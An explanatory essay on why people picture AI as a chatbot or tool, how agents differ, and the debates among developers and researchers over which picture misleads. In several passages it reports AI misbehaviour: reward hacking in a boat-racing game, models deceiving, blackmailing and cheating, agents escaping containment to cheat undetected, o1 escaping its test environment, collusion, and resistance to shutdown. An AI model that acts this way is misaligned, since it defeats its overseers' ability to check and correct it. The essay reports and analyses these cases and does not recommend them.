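# Why people picture AI as a chatbot or a tool, and where that picture misleads

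## Mental models, chatbots, tools and agents

A mental model is a person's working idea of what something is and how it behaves. People use mental models to predict how things will respond to their actions. Many people know artificial intelligence (AI) as a chatbot, a program that replies when somebody types a message, and think of it as a tool with clear limits and a person in charge. But once a person sets a goal, leading AI systems can also act on files, websites and other programs for hours, often while nobody watches. Researchers disagree about whether picturing AI as a chatbot or tool is a serious mistake, and some think it is a worse mistake to see AI as having a mind. The dispute may matter for law as well as for daily use, since what people think AI is could affect what they want governments to regulate.

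### Predicting a machine from the outside

The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed in 1943 that people carry "small-scale models" of reality and run them faster than real time to see roughly what is coming and decide what to do. Craik's example, which *Reasoning about possibilities* retells, was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine made of a crank, shafts and gears. It looks nothing like the sea or the moon, but it predicts the tides when someone turns the crank. On this view, a mental model can be good without resembling what it represents, as long as its predictions are right.

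Researchers who study how people use computers took up the idea. Carroll and Olson, in their 1980s review *Mental Models in Human-Computer Interaction*, defined a user's model as enough knowledge of a system to try out actions mentally before choosing one. Users need a model because most cannot see inside the machine and would learn little if they could. Their models are often poor. Carroll and Olson describe people who pressed a calculator's clear key several times when once would do, and experienced users who disagreed about which key press makes the calculator compute. According to *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of research on explaining AI to its users, a good model also includes knowledge of the system's limits.

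A wrong mental model can last for years. Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, interviewed people in Michigan about their thermostats and found two theories. In the feedback theory, which heating engineers accept as roughly right, the thermostat is a switch. It turns the furnace on when the room is too cold and off when the room is warm enough, and the furnace always runs at the same rate. In the valve theory, the dial works like a tap, so a higher setting makes the heat come out faster. Kempton estimated, from a few small studies, that a quarter to a half of Americans held at least part of the valve theory. It mostly did them little harm, and it even led them to predict correctly that turning the heat down at night saves fuel, which some believers in the feedback theory got wrong. Similarly, someone who only asks a chatbot for recipes and help with letters will see nothing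 that contradicts the idea that AI waits for a question and returns an answer.

One of the people in the thermostat study, whom Kempton calls Bill, shows how a mental model differs from an attitude and from a metaphor. Bill's model was that a higher setting would warm the house faster. His attitude was that turning the dial up high was "sinful", so he sometimes set it to the final temperature and put up with the cold, as someone with the opposite model would. He also compared the thermostat to a gas pedal, a metaphor that carried his model over from a machine he knew better.

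Two people can both expect an AI system to work through a long task alone, yet one may look forward to it while the other dreads it. Knowing that someone fears AI therefore tells us little about what they think it does. Experiments can separate people's mental models of AI from their attitudes toward it. In *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*, Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) gave 2,702 people, across four experiments, short descriptions of an AI that was autonomous, sentient (able to feel), both or neither. They then measured reactions such as how threatening people found AI. Descriptions of autonomy raised the sense of threat more than descriptions of sentience did. Changing someone's mental model can therefore change their attitude, but measuring each requires separate questions.

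Metaphors mislead when people apply them where the comparison no longer holds. Carroll and Olson report that people who moved from typewriters to word processors learned the letter keys easily but kept stumbling over the return key, which behaved differently on a computer. Slogans about AI can mislead in the same way. Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that phrases such as "stochastic parrots" and "a blurry JPEG of the Web" began as limited comparisons and became general theories of AI once people repeated them out of context.

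Researchers also often use "mental model" interchangeably with "folk theory", according to Sanchez, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *[MM/AI] Mental Models in Human-AI Interaction*, a proposal for a workshop on the subject. Some researchers interview people, while others ask them to draw the system or predict its behaviour. These methods rest on different assumptions about what a mental model is, which makes their results hard to compare.

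### From language model to agent

A language model is a neural network, in effect a very large set of adjustable numbers. Developers train it on text and often train it further on tasks. Given an input, it produces text or actions. In Lin's account, the model takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the cycle. The numbers inside the model stay fixed while people use it.

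A chatbot is a product in which a language model replies to a person's messages one turn at a time. It passes the conversation so far to the model, shows the reply, and does nothing until the next message arrives.

An agent is a language model that has a goal and the means to act, and that chooses and carries out many steps without a person directing each one. The technical change from chatbot to agent is smaller than it sounds. The model still produces text, but some of that text is now a request to use a tool, such as to open a file or run a command. Software around the model carries out the request and returns the result to the model as new input, and the model then produces its next request. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, calls this software a harness. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes agents from workflows, in which a programmer fixes the order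 of the steps in advance.

This small change can make a large difference to what the system can do. Lin cites a test of genomics questions on which a language model with access to public gene databases scored 0.83, while models without such tools scored between 0.00 and 0.44. Lin writes that the system changes but the predictor stays the same. A person who asks what "the AI" can do therefore needs to know which product it is and which tools it has.

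Definitions of an agent differ on borderline cases. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, a survey of 30 prominent products, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) required a system to work with little oversight, pursue a broad objective by breaking it into parts, change things outside the conversation, and cope with new or vaguely worded tasks. In practice, pursuing a broad objective meant using tools at least three times without step-by-step instructions. Staufer and colleagues also warn that words such as "choose" and "pursue" are shorthand for computation and do not imply intentions or consciousness.

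A multi-agent system consists of several agents that divide up work, pass results to one another or compete. Anthropic describes one common arrangement, in which a central model breaks a job into parts, hands them to worker models and combines the results. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* generally uses "agentic AI" only for such coordinated groups, though many writers use it for single agents too. People may find groups hard to picture. *Beliefs and Misconceptions around Integrated Conversational AI* (2026) cites experiments in which participants tended to see AI agents as one unified intelligence even when they saw evidence to the contrary.

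### One model, used in two ways

Suppose a programmer has written the log-in code for a website, and it fails its tests, which are small programs that check whether the code does what it should. The programmer pastes the error message into a chat window and asks what is wrong. The model replies with a likely cause and a suggested correction, which may be wrong because the model has only the pasted text and not the rest of the program. The programmer reads the reply, decides whether to believe it, edits the file, runs the tests again and perhaps comes back with a new error message.

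Now the programmer uses an agent product, such as Anthropic's Claude Code, to give the same model access to the files and let it run commands, then types a single instruction, "fix the failing tests." Anthropic's documentation describes a run like this turn by turn.

1. The model requests a run of the tests. The harness runs them and returns the output, which shows three failures.
2. The model requests two files, the log-in program and its tests, and receives their contents.
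3. The model edits the log-in program and requests another run of the tests. All three pass.
4. The model writes a one-sentence report and requests no tool. The absence of a request is what ends the loop.

The programmer wrote one sentence at the start and can read one at the end. Nobody told the model to look at the second file, and a different error in the first step would have led to different steps. Bigger jobs can chain dozens of such requests.

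| | In the chat | As an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses each step | The programmer | The model, within the goal and permissions that the programmer sets |
| What can change in the world | Nothing, until the programmer acts on the reply | Files, and anything else the programmer could do from the command line, including changes to remote systems |
| When a person looks | After every reply | Before each edit or command, now and then, or only at the end, depending on the settings |

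Some of these changes are easy to reverse. Claude Code copies each file before editing it, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, so the programmer can go back to the earlier version. It doesn't keep copies of remote databases or live websites. The programmer can interrupt at any moment, and developers who build the same loop into their own products can also cap its turns or spending.

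How often a person checks Claude Code's actions depends on a setting called the permission mode. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before editing files or running commands. In recent versions, people who work at a terminal start in auto mode, where an automatic classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks risky ones instead of asking. A University of Maryland course teaches students that Claude Code asks permission before doing anything risky. A student with that mental model would expect permission requests that rarely appear in auto mode.

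Small errors of this sort can have serious consequences. Sanchez and colleagues give the example of a programmer who believes that a coding agent cannot read files that version-control software has been set to ignore. If that belief is wrong, the programmer may unknowingly send sensitive data to an outside company. Staufer and colleagues also note that a chatbot often does damage through a person who acts on what it wrote, while an agent can do the damage directly.

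In six of the 30 products in the same index, an event such as a new email can start an agent without a user's instruction, and the agent then carries out the task with no human involvement. A single chat window may also handle everything from answering questions to acting on websites, so users may not realise which requests will have consequences outside the conversation.

### The chatbot picture and the tool picture

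People can easily confuse two everyday mental models of AI. In the chatbot picture, AI waits for a question and returns an answer. In the tool picture, AI is an instrument with a limited function and no goals of its own, and a person is in charge of it. Someone who treats ChatGPT as a faster encyclopedia holds both.

A person can hold the chatbot picture without the tool picture. Users of AI companions, products that act as a friend or partner, know AI through conversation, and *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) describes their particularly strong tendency to personify it, inferring that it has its own traits and personality. They hardly see it as a tool. The reverse is more likely in an office. A manager who sets up an agent to update customer records whenever an email comes in may regard it as ordinary business software, and nobody chats with it.

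The two pictures also fail in different cases. The agent that repaired the log-in program clearly doesn't fit the chatbot picture, since it ran commands and rewrote a file between one message and the next. It still mostly fits the tool picture, because a person set the goal and the agent stopped when the tests passed. Arguing that AI is no longer a tool requires further evidence about how much control people keep and whether agents stick to the goals they are given.

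The film robot is by far the oldest of these images, and it fits neither the chatbot picture nor the tool picture. Pauketat and colleagues note that the word "robot" first appeared in a play in which the robots rebel. Films continued the theme, from the computer HAL 9000 in 1968 to the Terminator in 1984. In November 2022 OpenAI released ChatGPT, which let anyone with a web browser talk with a language model. Agents soon followed. Of the 30 in Staufer and colleagues' index, 24 came out or gained major new abilities to act in 2024 or 2025. In 2026 OpenClaw, an agent that people can run on their own computers, drew new attention and worry. ChatGPT still has a box to type in, but users can now also use that box to have it work on other people's websites.

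## The view that the chatbot picture hides what advanced AI does

Several AI developers think the public badly misunderstands AI. OpenAI wrote in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that "most of the world still thinks about AI as chatbots and better search", and called the gap between how most people use AI and what it can do "immense". The strongest version of this view holds that people expect AI to behave like a chatbot, so they draw conclusions that are sensible for a chatbot but wrong for an agent.

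### Who argues this

Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, made the case with a childhood memory in the talk "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear", reprinted in Clark's *Import AI 431* (2025). As a child, Clark saw shapes in a dark bedroom, turned on the light and found a pile of clothes on a chair. Clark said that with AI, the light goes on and the shapes really are creatures. Clark called AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and said anyone who doesn't believe in the creature is "guaranteed to lose". Clark said the argument doesn't depend on AI having a mind, though the word "creature" suggests one. Some models act as if they were aware of what they are. This may come from self-awareness or from imitating people, but Clark finds it frightening either way because nobody can fully explain or predict it.

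In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Clark's fellow co-founder Dario Amodei worries about "powerful AI", which by his definition "does not just passively answer questions". It can be given a task that takes hours, days or weeks and do the work as a smart employee would, asking when something is unclear. Amodei thought such a system might be one or two years away, or much further away, but agents could already handle some tasks of several hours when the essay came out in January 2026.

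Two weeks later Matt Shumer, who runs a company that makes AI writing software, wrote *Something big is happening in AI* (2026) for friends and relatives outside the industry. The essay had more than 80 million reported views, according to Wikipedia's *Something Big Is Happening*. Shumer argues that "the gap between public perception and current reality is now enormous", and that this is dangerous because it keeps people from preparing, above all for changes to their jobs.

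People outside the companies have made similar arguments. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, quoted by the writer Arlene Goldbard, says that AIs "are agents, not tools". He gives the example that AI, unlike an atomic bomb, can decide whom to bomb. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, published a more cautious account after a workshop with people from universities, government, industry and civil society. In *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024) reported that the gap between generating text and taking actions might be much smaller than people had assumed, and urged policymakers to prepare.

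Clark and Harari mainly attack the tool picture, while OpenAI and Shumer mainly attack the chatbot picture, which takes less proof.

### Five conclusions people draw from "it answers when asked"

Somebody who knows AI as a thing that answers questions could easily conclude that:

- it does nothing unasked
- closing the window stops it
- the free product shows what AI can do
- its mistakes are wrong sentences
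- there is one of it.

A chatbot does nothing unasked. An agent also starts from a request, but the request doesn't specify the steps. Shumer describes asking for an app in a few sentences, after which the system wrote tens of thousands of lines of code, opened the app, clicked through its buttons, changed whatever didn't work well, and only then reported that it was ready. This is still ordinary delegation, much like hiring a contractor.

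Amodei makes a stronger claim, that AI may do things nobody wants. One objection is that an AI, like a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner, would have no source for a murderous impulse. Amodei replies that developers grow these models more than they build them, and that the models have already shown deception, blackmail and cheating. Some of that evidence comes from staged experiments, which critics regard as entrapment. Amodei answers that ordinary training may contain similar traps that developers notice only afterwards.

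Clark gives an older and simpler example, from a 2016 experiment that he and Amodei described while both worked at OpenAI. Researchers trained a program to score points in a boat-racing game. The boat never finished the race. It kept circling through the same high-scoring barrel, hitting walls and catching fire, because that earned more points. The researchers hadn't asked for this behaviour, but it followed from the goal they set and required no hidden impulse. This makes it a better reply to the Roomba objection than the blackmail experiments are.

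Closing the window ends a chat, since the model computes only while it is producing a reply. Shumer, by contrast, describes giving the AI an instruction, leaving it alone for four hours and returning to a finished job. An agent that runs on the user's laptop may well stop when they close the program, but one that runs on a company's servers can carry on. In either case, closing the program will not recall an email the agent has already sent.

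Most agents also belong to somebody else. In a lecture at Oxford in May 2026 (*Import AI 458*), Clark described colleagues at Anthropic who no longer wrote code themselves and instead set the company's models to work and checked the results. He compared the company to "an ecology filled with agents running around and doing stuff", and said staff were building instruments to observe it and work out which behaviour was normal. This is internal use, in which a company uses its own AI systems, including unreleased ones, and members of the public have no chat window they can close to stop them.

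The complaint that people misjudge AI by relying on the free product predates today's agents. People sensibly judge most software this way, because the free version is a sample of the paid one. In December 2023 the business professor Ethan Mollick, quoted in Willison (2023), described asking audiences which version of ChatGPT they had used. Nearly everyone raised a hand for the free version, and almost no one did for GPT-4, the stronger model. Shumer compares judging AI by free ChatGPT to judging smartphones by a flip phone, and says the free version lags by over a year.

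The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode ran on a much older and weaker model, although people naturally expect the AI they can talk to aloud to be the smartest one. Users could check this for themselves, because when asked in April 2026, the voice mode gave its knowledge cutoff as April 2024. Willison was responding to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who had noted that the voice mode stumbled over silly questions while OpenAI's paid coding agent could spend an hour restructuring an entire codebase. Karpathy attributed the difference to the fact that code can pass or fail a test, which gives developers a clear signal to train on, and to how well businesses pay for it. If he is right, AI has improved fastest at work that most people never see it do.

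People who pay for a better model may still picture AI as a chatbot. In *Import AI 438*, Clark (2025) describes getting Claude Code to build a simulation of predators and prey in about five minutes, a project that had once taken Clark several weeks. Someone who asks the same model how to keep a roast turkey moist doesn't see this ability, so the advances stay "mostly hidden". Clark thinks better interfaces would solve only part of the problem, because finding out what AI can do also takes curiosity, money and spare time.

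The belief that AI's mistakes are wrong sentences is also largely true of chatbots. A chatbot may invent a court case, but a reader can look it up before acting on it. Toner and colleagues contrast a chatbot that advises a hacker with a system that carries out the break-in itself. As a test, they also asked an agent to reserve a particular book at a particular library branch in Washington, and it reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. Somebody then had to notice the reservation and cancel it. With a payment or a hospital appointment, the same kind of mistake would be more serious.

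Toner and colleagues said that the agents of 2024 failed too often to be of much use. Better agents make fewer errors at each step, but people then check fewer steps. Shumer had been guiding the AI and editing its work, but a couple of months later began to "describe the outcome and leave".

Finally, the chatbot picture hides that an AI system can be many agents working at once. A chatbot has one name and one text box, so people naturally think of it as one thing. Even ChatGPT holds a great many conversations at once, though each user sees only their own. Amodei imagines millions of copies of a powerful model, each working at 10 to 100 times human speed, on separate tasks or together, and calls them a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". Clark gives smaller examples that had already happened. In one experiment at Anthropic, a single person ran a team of nine research agents, and others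 there were learning to manage tens or hundreds each.

Running many AI systems at once changes the risks as well as the output, in ways that a person who pictures a single assistant would have no reason to think of. Amodei doubts that many AI systems would keep one another in check as people do, because companies train their models in similar ways and may build many systems from a few underlying models. A flaw in one could then turn up in all of them at once. Toner and colleagues add that agents might collude.

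### Whether people ask for checks on things they don't know exist

Holders of this view often add a political claim. If people don't know that agents work for hours unwatched, or that companies use unreleased systems internally, they will not ask for anyone to check on these systems, and lawmakers and companies will feel less pressure to do so. Clark's 2025 talk relies on that pressure. It urges the audience to press companies like Clark's own for economic data ("Force us to share economic data"), monitoring for harm to mental health and children, and published details about AI systems that pursue the wrong goals. Someone who pictures AI as a chatbot could easily make the first two demands but would be less likely to think of the third.

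In the Oxford lecture, Clark said that society's choices depend on how far people accept what is happening, and he compared the alternative to the late response to COVID. Amodei wants companies to monitor their models in internal and public use and disclose the problems they find, so that users and researchers know what to watch for. Toner and colleagues found that even specialists had very limited ways to measure agents' abilities and effects.

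These essays don't establish this empirical claim, and they contain evidence against its simplest form. Clark said "Generally, people know what's going on" in the same talk in which he warned of people pretending the creature was a pile of clothes. Amodei writes in a footnote that the public seems very concerned about AI's risks, and that policymakers are ignoring them. People can evidently want AI regulated without knowing much about agents. A more defensible version of the claim is that the chatbot picture leads people to worry about the wrong things. Amodei thinks the public is right to worry about jobs but wrong to worry about AI's use of water. To test either version, researchers would have to find out whether people who learn about agents ask for more or different oversight than people who don't.

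Not everyone who thinks the public underrates AI wants more rules. OpenAI calls for oversight that matches what AI systems can do, but in the same statement it says that almost all uses of the technology available at the time should face minimal additional regulation.

### Do company leaders exaggerate?

Clark, Amodei and Shumer all profit when people believe AI is powerful. Quartz described Amodei's warning as coming "from a podium built out of venture capital". The blogger Rajat lists Shumer's writing-software company, AI investment fund and paid speaking, and concludes that "every dollar of AI hype flows toward his businesses". Shumer discloses that he builds and invests in AI, but he also tells readers to take out a paid subscription.

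The same suspicion applies to OpenAI. In January 2026, its *AI for self empowerment* called on the world to track the "capability overhang", its term for the gap between what AI can do and the value people get from it. heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* noted that the company badly needed revenue. It also questioned OpenAI's figure that 19 percent of ChatGPT's business users had never tried its data analysis, since those users may have had no data to analyse. The same criticism can fairly be made of the inference about the free product, because people may use AI lightly because they need little from it, not because they misunderstand it.

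One reply is that the warnings also work against the companies' interests. Amodei publicises bad behaviour by Anthropic's own models and supported disclosure laws in California and New York. These laws apply to firms like Anthropic but exempt companies with under $500 million in annual revenue, which counters the usual suspicion that big companies support rules to burden their smaller rivals. Still, disclosure is a light burden. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* points out that California's law came almost three years after ChatGPT, while Amodei thinks powerful AI may be only one or two years away. It argues that someone who believed that should ask for much more. By contrast, Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, valued the remedies above the warnings.

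Commercial interest can also lead people to play down AI. Clark says some people spend "tremendous amounts of money" persuading the public that AI is just a tool, and a company that wants to avoid regulation has good reason to make its products sound tame. A speaker's motives therefore don't show which picture is right.

Who can check the claim matters more. Anyone with a subscription can test whether an agent will work for an hour unattended, and people with nothing to sell, such as the workshop's academics, describe the difference between advising and acting much as the companies do. Shumer's report that the finished apps are "usually perfect" deserves less trust. Clark's account of life inside Anthropic is the hardest to check, since outsiders mostly have to rely on what the company says. That is a good reason to doubt the details and to want disclosure that doesn't depend on what companies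 choose to reveal.

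## The view that AI is rightly pictured as a tool

People who call AI a tool may be making any of three claims. The first is that AI systems are tools because people control them. The second is that engineers should build AI as a tool, which would be pointless advice if all AI were one already. The third is that calling AI a tool keeps people answerable for what it does. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the others. For example, some of the strongest support for building AI as a tool comes from researchers who fear that it is ceasing to be one. AI experts also disagree about whether to picture it as a tool or as an agent.

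### AI as a normal technology

The best-known case that AI is a tool is Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute. The two computer scientists regard AI as a tool that people "can and should remain in control of", and reject the idea of it as something like a separate species. They mainly defend one part of the everyday tool picture, that a person is in charge. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, though a reader could easily take the title to mean that AI will never amount to much. A law scholar's review on Jotwell predicted that people would misinterpret the label, and noted that the argument doesn't extend to laws against present harms such as deepfakes.

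Much of the essay is about how quickly new technology takes effect. Researchers can invent a better method quickly, but companies then have to build products from it, people have to decide to use them, and organisations have to change how they work. Electric dynamos did little to raise measured productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factory owners had to rearrange whole buildings around production lines before they gained much. Narayanan and Kapoor see the same pattern in AI, citing a study from August 2024 in which 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of all working hours.

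Where mistakes are costly, they expect adoption to be even slower. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in internal tests but then missed two thirds of cases. One of its inputs during testing was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which showed that the doctor already suspected it.

People could be slow to adopt even a machine they couldn't control, so slow adoption doesn't make AI a tool. But it does give them time to work out how to stay in control. Narayanan and Kapoor have little faith in making a person approve every action, because they think the person would start to approve actions without checking them, or a less scrupulous competitor would win. They prefer methods that engineers already use, such as circuit breakers that halt a system when it crosses a safety threshold, and "least privilege",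 which gives a system access only to what its task requires. They also recommend making actions reversible, as Claude Code does when it copies a file before editing it.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that an AI that pursued an innocent goal in a terrible way would be stopped long before anyone trusted it with important decisions. They give the example of a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it. They also discuss the boat-racing program that Clark cites as a warning, and think an agent trained that way would be more ineffective than dangerous in the real world.

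This argument is weakest against a system that behaves well in small jobs and badly in large ones. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, but they consider it an engineering problem. In September 2026 the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio gave more evidence in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, describing agents that had escaped their containment to cheat on tasks while trying to avoid detection. Passing early tests evidently doesn't guarantee good behaviour later. But people did find out about these agents, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect.

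Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, reject the word "tool". In *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven. Their example is OpenAI's o1 model, which escaped its test environment to fix broken tests. They say that if a screwdriver could plan and carry out an escape from its toolbox, people should stop thinking of it as just a tool. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept the story and still call o1 a tool, because its developers stayed in control. The two sides disagree about whether that control will last as AI improves.

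Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, put more weight on how capable AI may become. They call it "a transformative general-purpose technology" and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on what AI can do. They chart opinions on two axes: how seriously people take AI's potential, and how seriously they take the obstacles to its use. They say many company leaders and some of the industry's fiercest critics take only the potential seriously, while people who want to protect existing institutions from AI often take only the obstacles seriously.

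A sceptic may answer the hope that AI will quickly cure nearly every disease by saying that clinical trials would still take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree about the trials, but then ask how to make them faster. They also take seriously the possibility of AI automating AI research. In their own test, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers that leading agents wrote, but Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat it with better models. They see a widening gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

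Rapid adoption of AI in work with serious consequences could refute a theory like this, but new abilities alone can't. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves named the adoption rate as something to track. The theory also doesn't support somebody who thinks of AI as a tool because a chatbot once got an easy question wrong.

### Large models as libraries and markets

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues compare AI to print and markets in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), and say it is a mistake to view large models mainly as intelligent agents. They point out that a market price sums up what many buyers and sellers know, so nobody has to understand the whole economy to use it. A large model similarly condenses a vast amount of human writing and lets people rework it. On this view, somebody who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter is really dealing with thousands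 of earlier job applicants, as well as the workers whose ratings helped to train the model.

The authors suggest that using a chatbot seems like talking to somebody because people find large social systems hard to think about and so turn them into characters, as they have always done in stories. They write, "Chatbots are the successor to Hercules, Anansi, and Peter Rabbit." Comparing AI with print doesn't imply that AI is harmless, since advances in printing helped to bring about the French Revolution. The comparison raises different questions, such as who profits when a model draws on other people's writing and whether culture will become more uniform.

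Farrell and colleagues contrast large models with people and animals, who act in a changing world, revise their ideas as evidence comes in and set themselves new goals. They accept that artificial systems might do this one day. Their statement that large models "simply sample and generate text and images" was a fair description of most chatbots in March 2025, but it fits an agent less well. The agent that repaired the log-in program read the result of each test and used it to choose its next step.

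Unlike a library catalogue, the model inside an agent is trained to get things done, though Lin describes the agent as only a text predictor with some software around it. Bengio explains that companies first train a model to imitate human writing and then train it by trial and error, including on tasks that it must complete by using software or dealing with people. The trial-and-error training makes the model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward.

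Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, another author of the *Science* article, defended the comparison in *AI as Social Technology* (2026). In their view, anyone who expects large models to become "self-motivated agents" misunderstands what kind of thing they are. But an agent can work for four hours on someone else's instructions without having motives of its own, so the chatbot picture can be wrong even if Farrell and Shalizi are right.

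### Advice without action

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed "tool AI" in May 2012 in a critique of the Singularity Institute. The institute wanted to make sure any future superintelligent AI would be friendly to humans, and Karnofsky thought it had overlooked an easier option. His example, reposted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. The driver can take that route, change the settings or ignore it, and Google Maps has no goal that tricking anyone would serve.

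Karnofsky described tools and agents as programs that both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given a set of data. A tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including the action's likely effects and which other actions would score well, whereas an agent simply carries out the action. Karnofsky thought programmers could usually separate the two steps and write the version that summarises. Because that program has no instruction to maximise the quantity in the world, he considered it a category error to say that it wants anything. He thought this should be the default picture of how very advanced AI would work, since nearly all existing software worked that way.

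One difficulty is that people can approve advice they don't understand. A commenter on the repost imagined asking such a program for peace on earth. The program tells the user to press Enter to achieve peace, and two years later the only sound left is crickets. Karnofsky would answer that a good tool also explains its reasoning and the effects it expects. Today's language models can write out reasons, but nobody can inspect one and find a complete list of the options it considered, with a score for each.

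*Tools want to become agents* describes another, less obvious problem. Someone who asks a tool AI for the best plan wants one that makes good use of the available resources, and the AI itself may be the best of those resources. If they ask how to run a warehouse cheaply, an honest answer could be to let the AI run it.

Karnofsky was largely right that the two steps can be separated, since one language model can power both a chatbot and an agent. But this makes the power to act as easy to add as to leave out. Commenters pointed out at the time that anyone with the technology to build a tool could also build an agent. Karnofsky had considered that people might release an agent to get ahead of their rivals, but he thought they would be ignoring common sense about safety and that the remedy was security to stop them. He pictured a reckless programmer, whereas agents are now sold by large companies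 as subscriptions.

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler described a large collection of AI services as an alternative to one very intelligent machine. Each service would have a bounded job, such as translating a document or checking a design. Some would develop new services, so the collection could keep improving without any single agent pursuing long-term goals. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* takes Drexler's model to suggest that advanced AI need not be agentic or seek power by default, though there may be pressure in that direction. Drexler accepted that concerns about agents are important, writing in a passage quoted in *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* that their importance is "assumed, not debated". Today's multi-agent systems divide up work much as he imagined, but their components are often agents themselves.

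Other people have political reasons for wanting AI to be a tool. In *How AI Fails Us*, Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues (2021) object to the aim of building autonomous machines that outperform humans. They think it concentrates power in an engineering elite, and would prefer AI that helps people create and cooperate. *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) argues that chatbots give users only an illusion of control, and proposes more systems that don't converse. A person can therefore want AI to be a tool and still dislike chatbots.

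### Bengio's Scientist AI

Bengio wants AI to be built as a tool because he thinks agents are dangerous. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that an AI can reach almost any goal more easily if it stays switched on and gains more control over its surroundings. It could therefore come to resist being shut down even if nobody gave it that goal. While it was still weaker than humans, its best strategy would be to hide that resistance. They think competition between companies and between countries increases the danger because it favours more autonomous systems. They can't say how likely a catastrophe is, but since it could include human extinction, they think developers should find a safer path before going further.

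Bengio's view of what AI is becoming is closer to Clark and Amodei's than to Narayanan and Kapoor's, so citing his proposal as evidence that AI is only a tool gets his argument backwards. In *Introducing LawZero*, which announced the non-profit he set up to build the safer kind of AI he proposes, he asks whether it is reasonable to train AI that is "more and more agentic" without understanding the possible consequences.

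Bengio and colleagues break agency down into intelligence, goal-directedness and affordances, meaning the actions open to a system. A person who is completely paralysed may be very intelligent and still have no affordances. The proposed "Scientist AI" would have intelligence but no goals. One part of it would generate theories to explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. Developers would train it to output the correct probability of a statement given the evidence, rather than answers that people like. Bengio and colleagues expect more computing power to make it safer by bringing its answers closer to the correct probabilities, but they think more computing power makes agents riskier.

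Even a prediction can influence events. If an AI forecast that a candidate would lose, supporters might stay at home and make the forecast come true, and an AI with hidden aims could exploit this. One proposed solution is to have the AI predict what would happen in an imagined world where it doesn't exist or can't influence anything.

The Scientist AI is also meant to restrain agents. Suppose an agent proposes to delete a database, and the Scientist AI estimates a 3 percent chance that this would cause serious harm. If people have set the limit at 1 percent, the system blocks the deletion. The agent is still an agent, but the Scientist AI, which has no goals of its own, checks its actions.

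The same paper explains how somebody could undo all this by making the Scientist AI part of an agent. They could ask it how to achieve a goal, carry out the answer, tell it what happened and ask again. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) announced a mathematical framework for an AI that makes honest predictions without pursuing goals of its own. But the paper behind the announcement, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by Bengio and 15 co-authors, acknowledges that its guarantees don't stop anyone from using the predictor as part of an agent. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* is more pessimistic, and expects the design to have the same kind of alignment failures as agents. If the mathematics holds, Bengio may have a way to build a tool that stays honest, but he would still need companies to prefer it or governments to require it.

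### Whether competition favours agents

The writer Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016, that agents will beat tools both in the market and at learning. The market argument uses Amdahl's law, which limits how much faster a process can get when only part of it speeds up. If people take up a share *h* of the total time, even an infinitely fast AI can make the whole process at most 1/*h* times faster. For example, if a programmer spends ten minutes of an hour-long job approving steps, a faster AI can make the job at most six times faster. As AI gets faster, waiting for the person takes up a larger share of the time.

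People can also become a source of errors. In "advanced chess", a human and a program play as a team. Grandmasters at first chose most moves and used the program to catch blunders, but by around 2007, according to Gwern, teams increasingly lost because of human mistakes, such as clicking on the wrong square. Gwern adds that customers mostly want results, and would rather arrive without having to drive than get excellent directions.

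Gwern argues that an agent can learn faster by choosing which examples to study, how long to think about a problem and what experiment to try next. Gwern also offers a short proof. An agent can always act as a tool by only answering questions, so the best agent should do at least as well as the best tool, provided it has enough data to learn when to hold back. But the proof only covers performance, and an agent that performs better can also do more harm.

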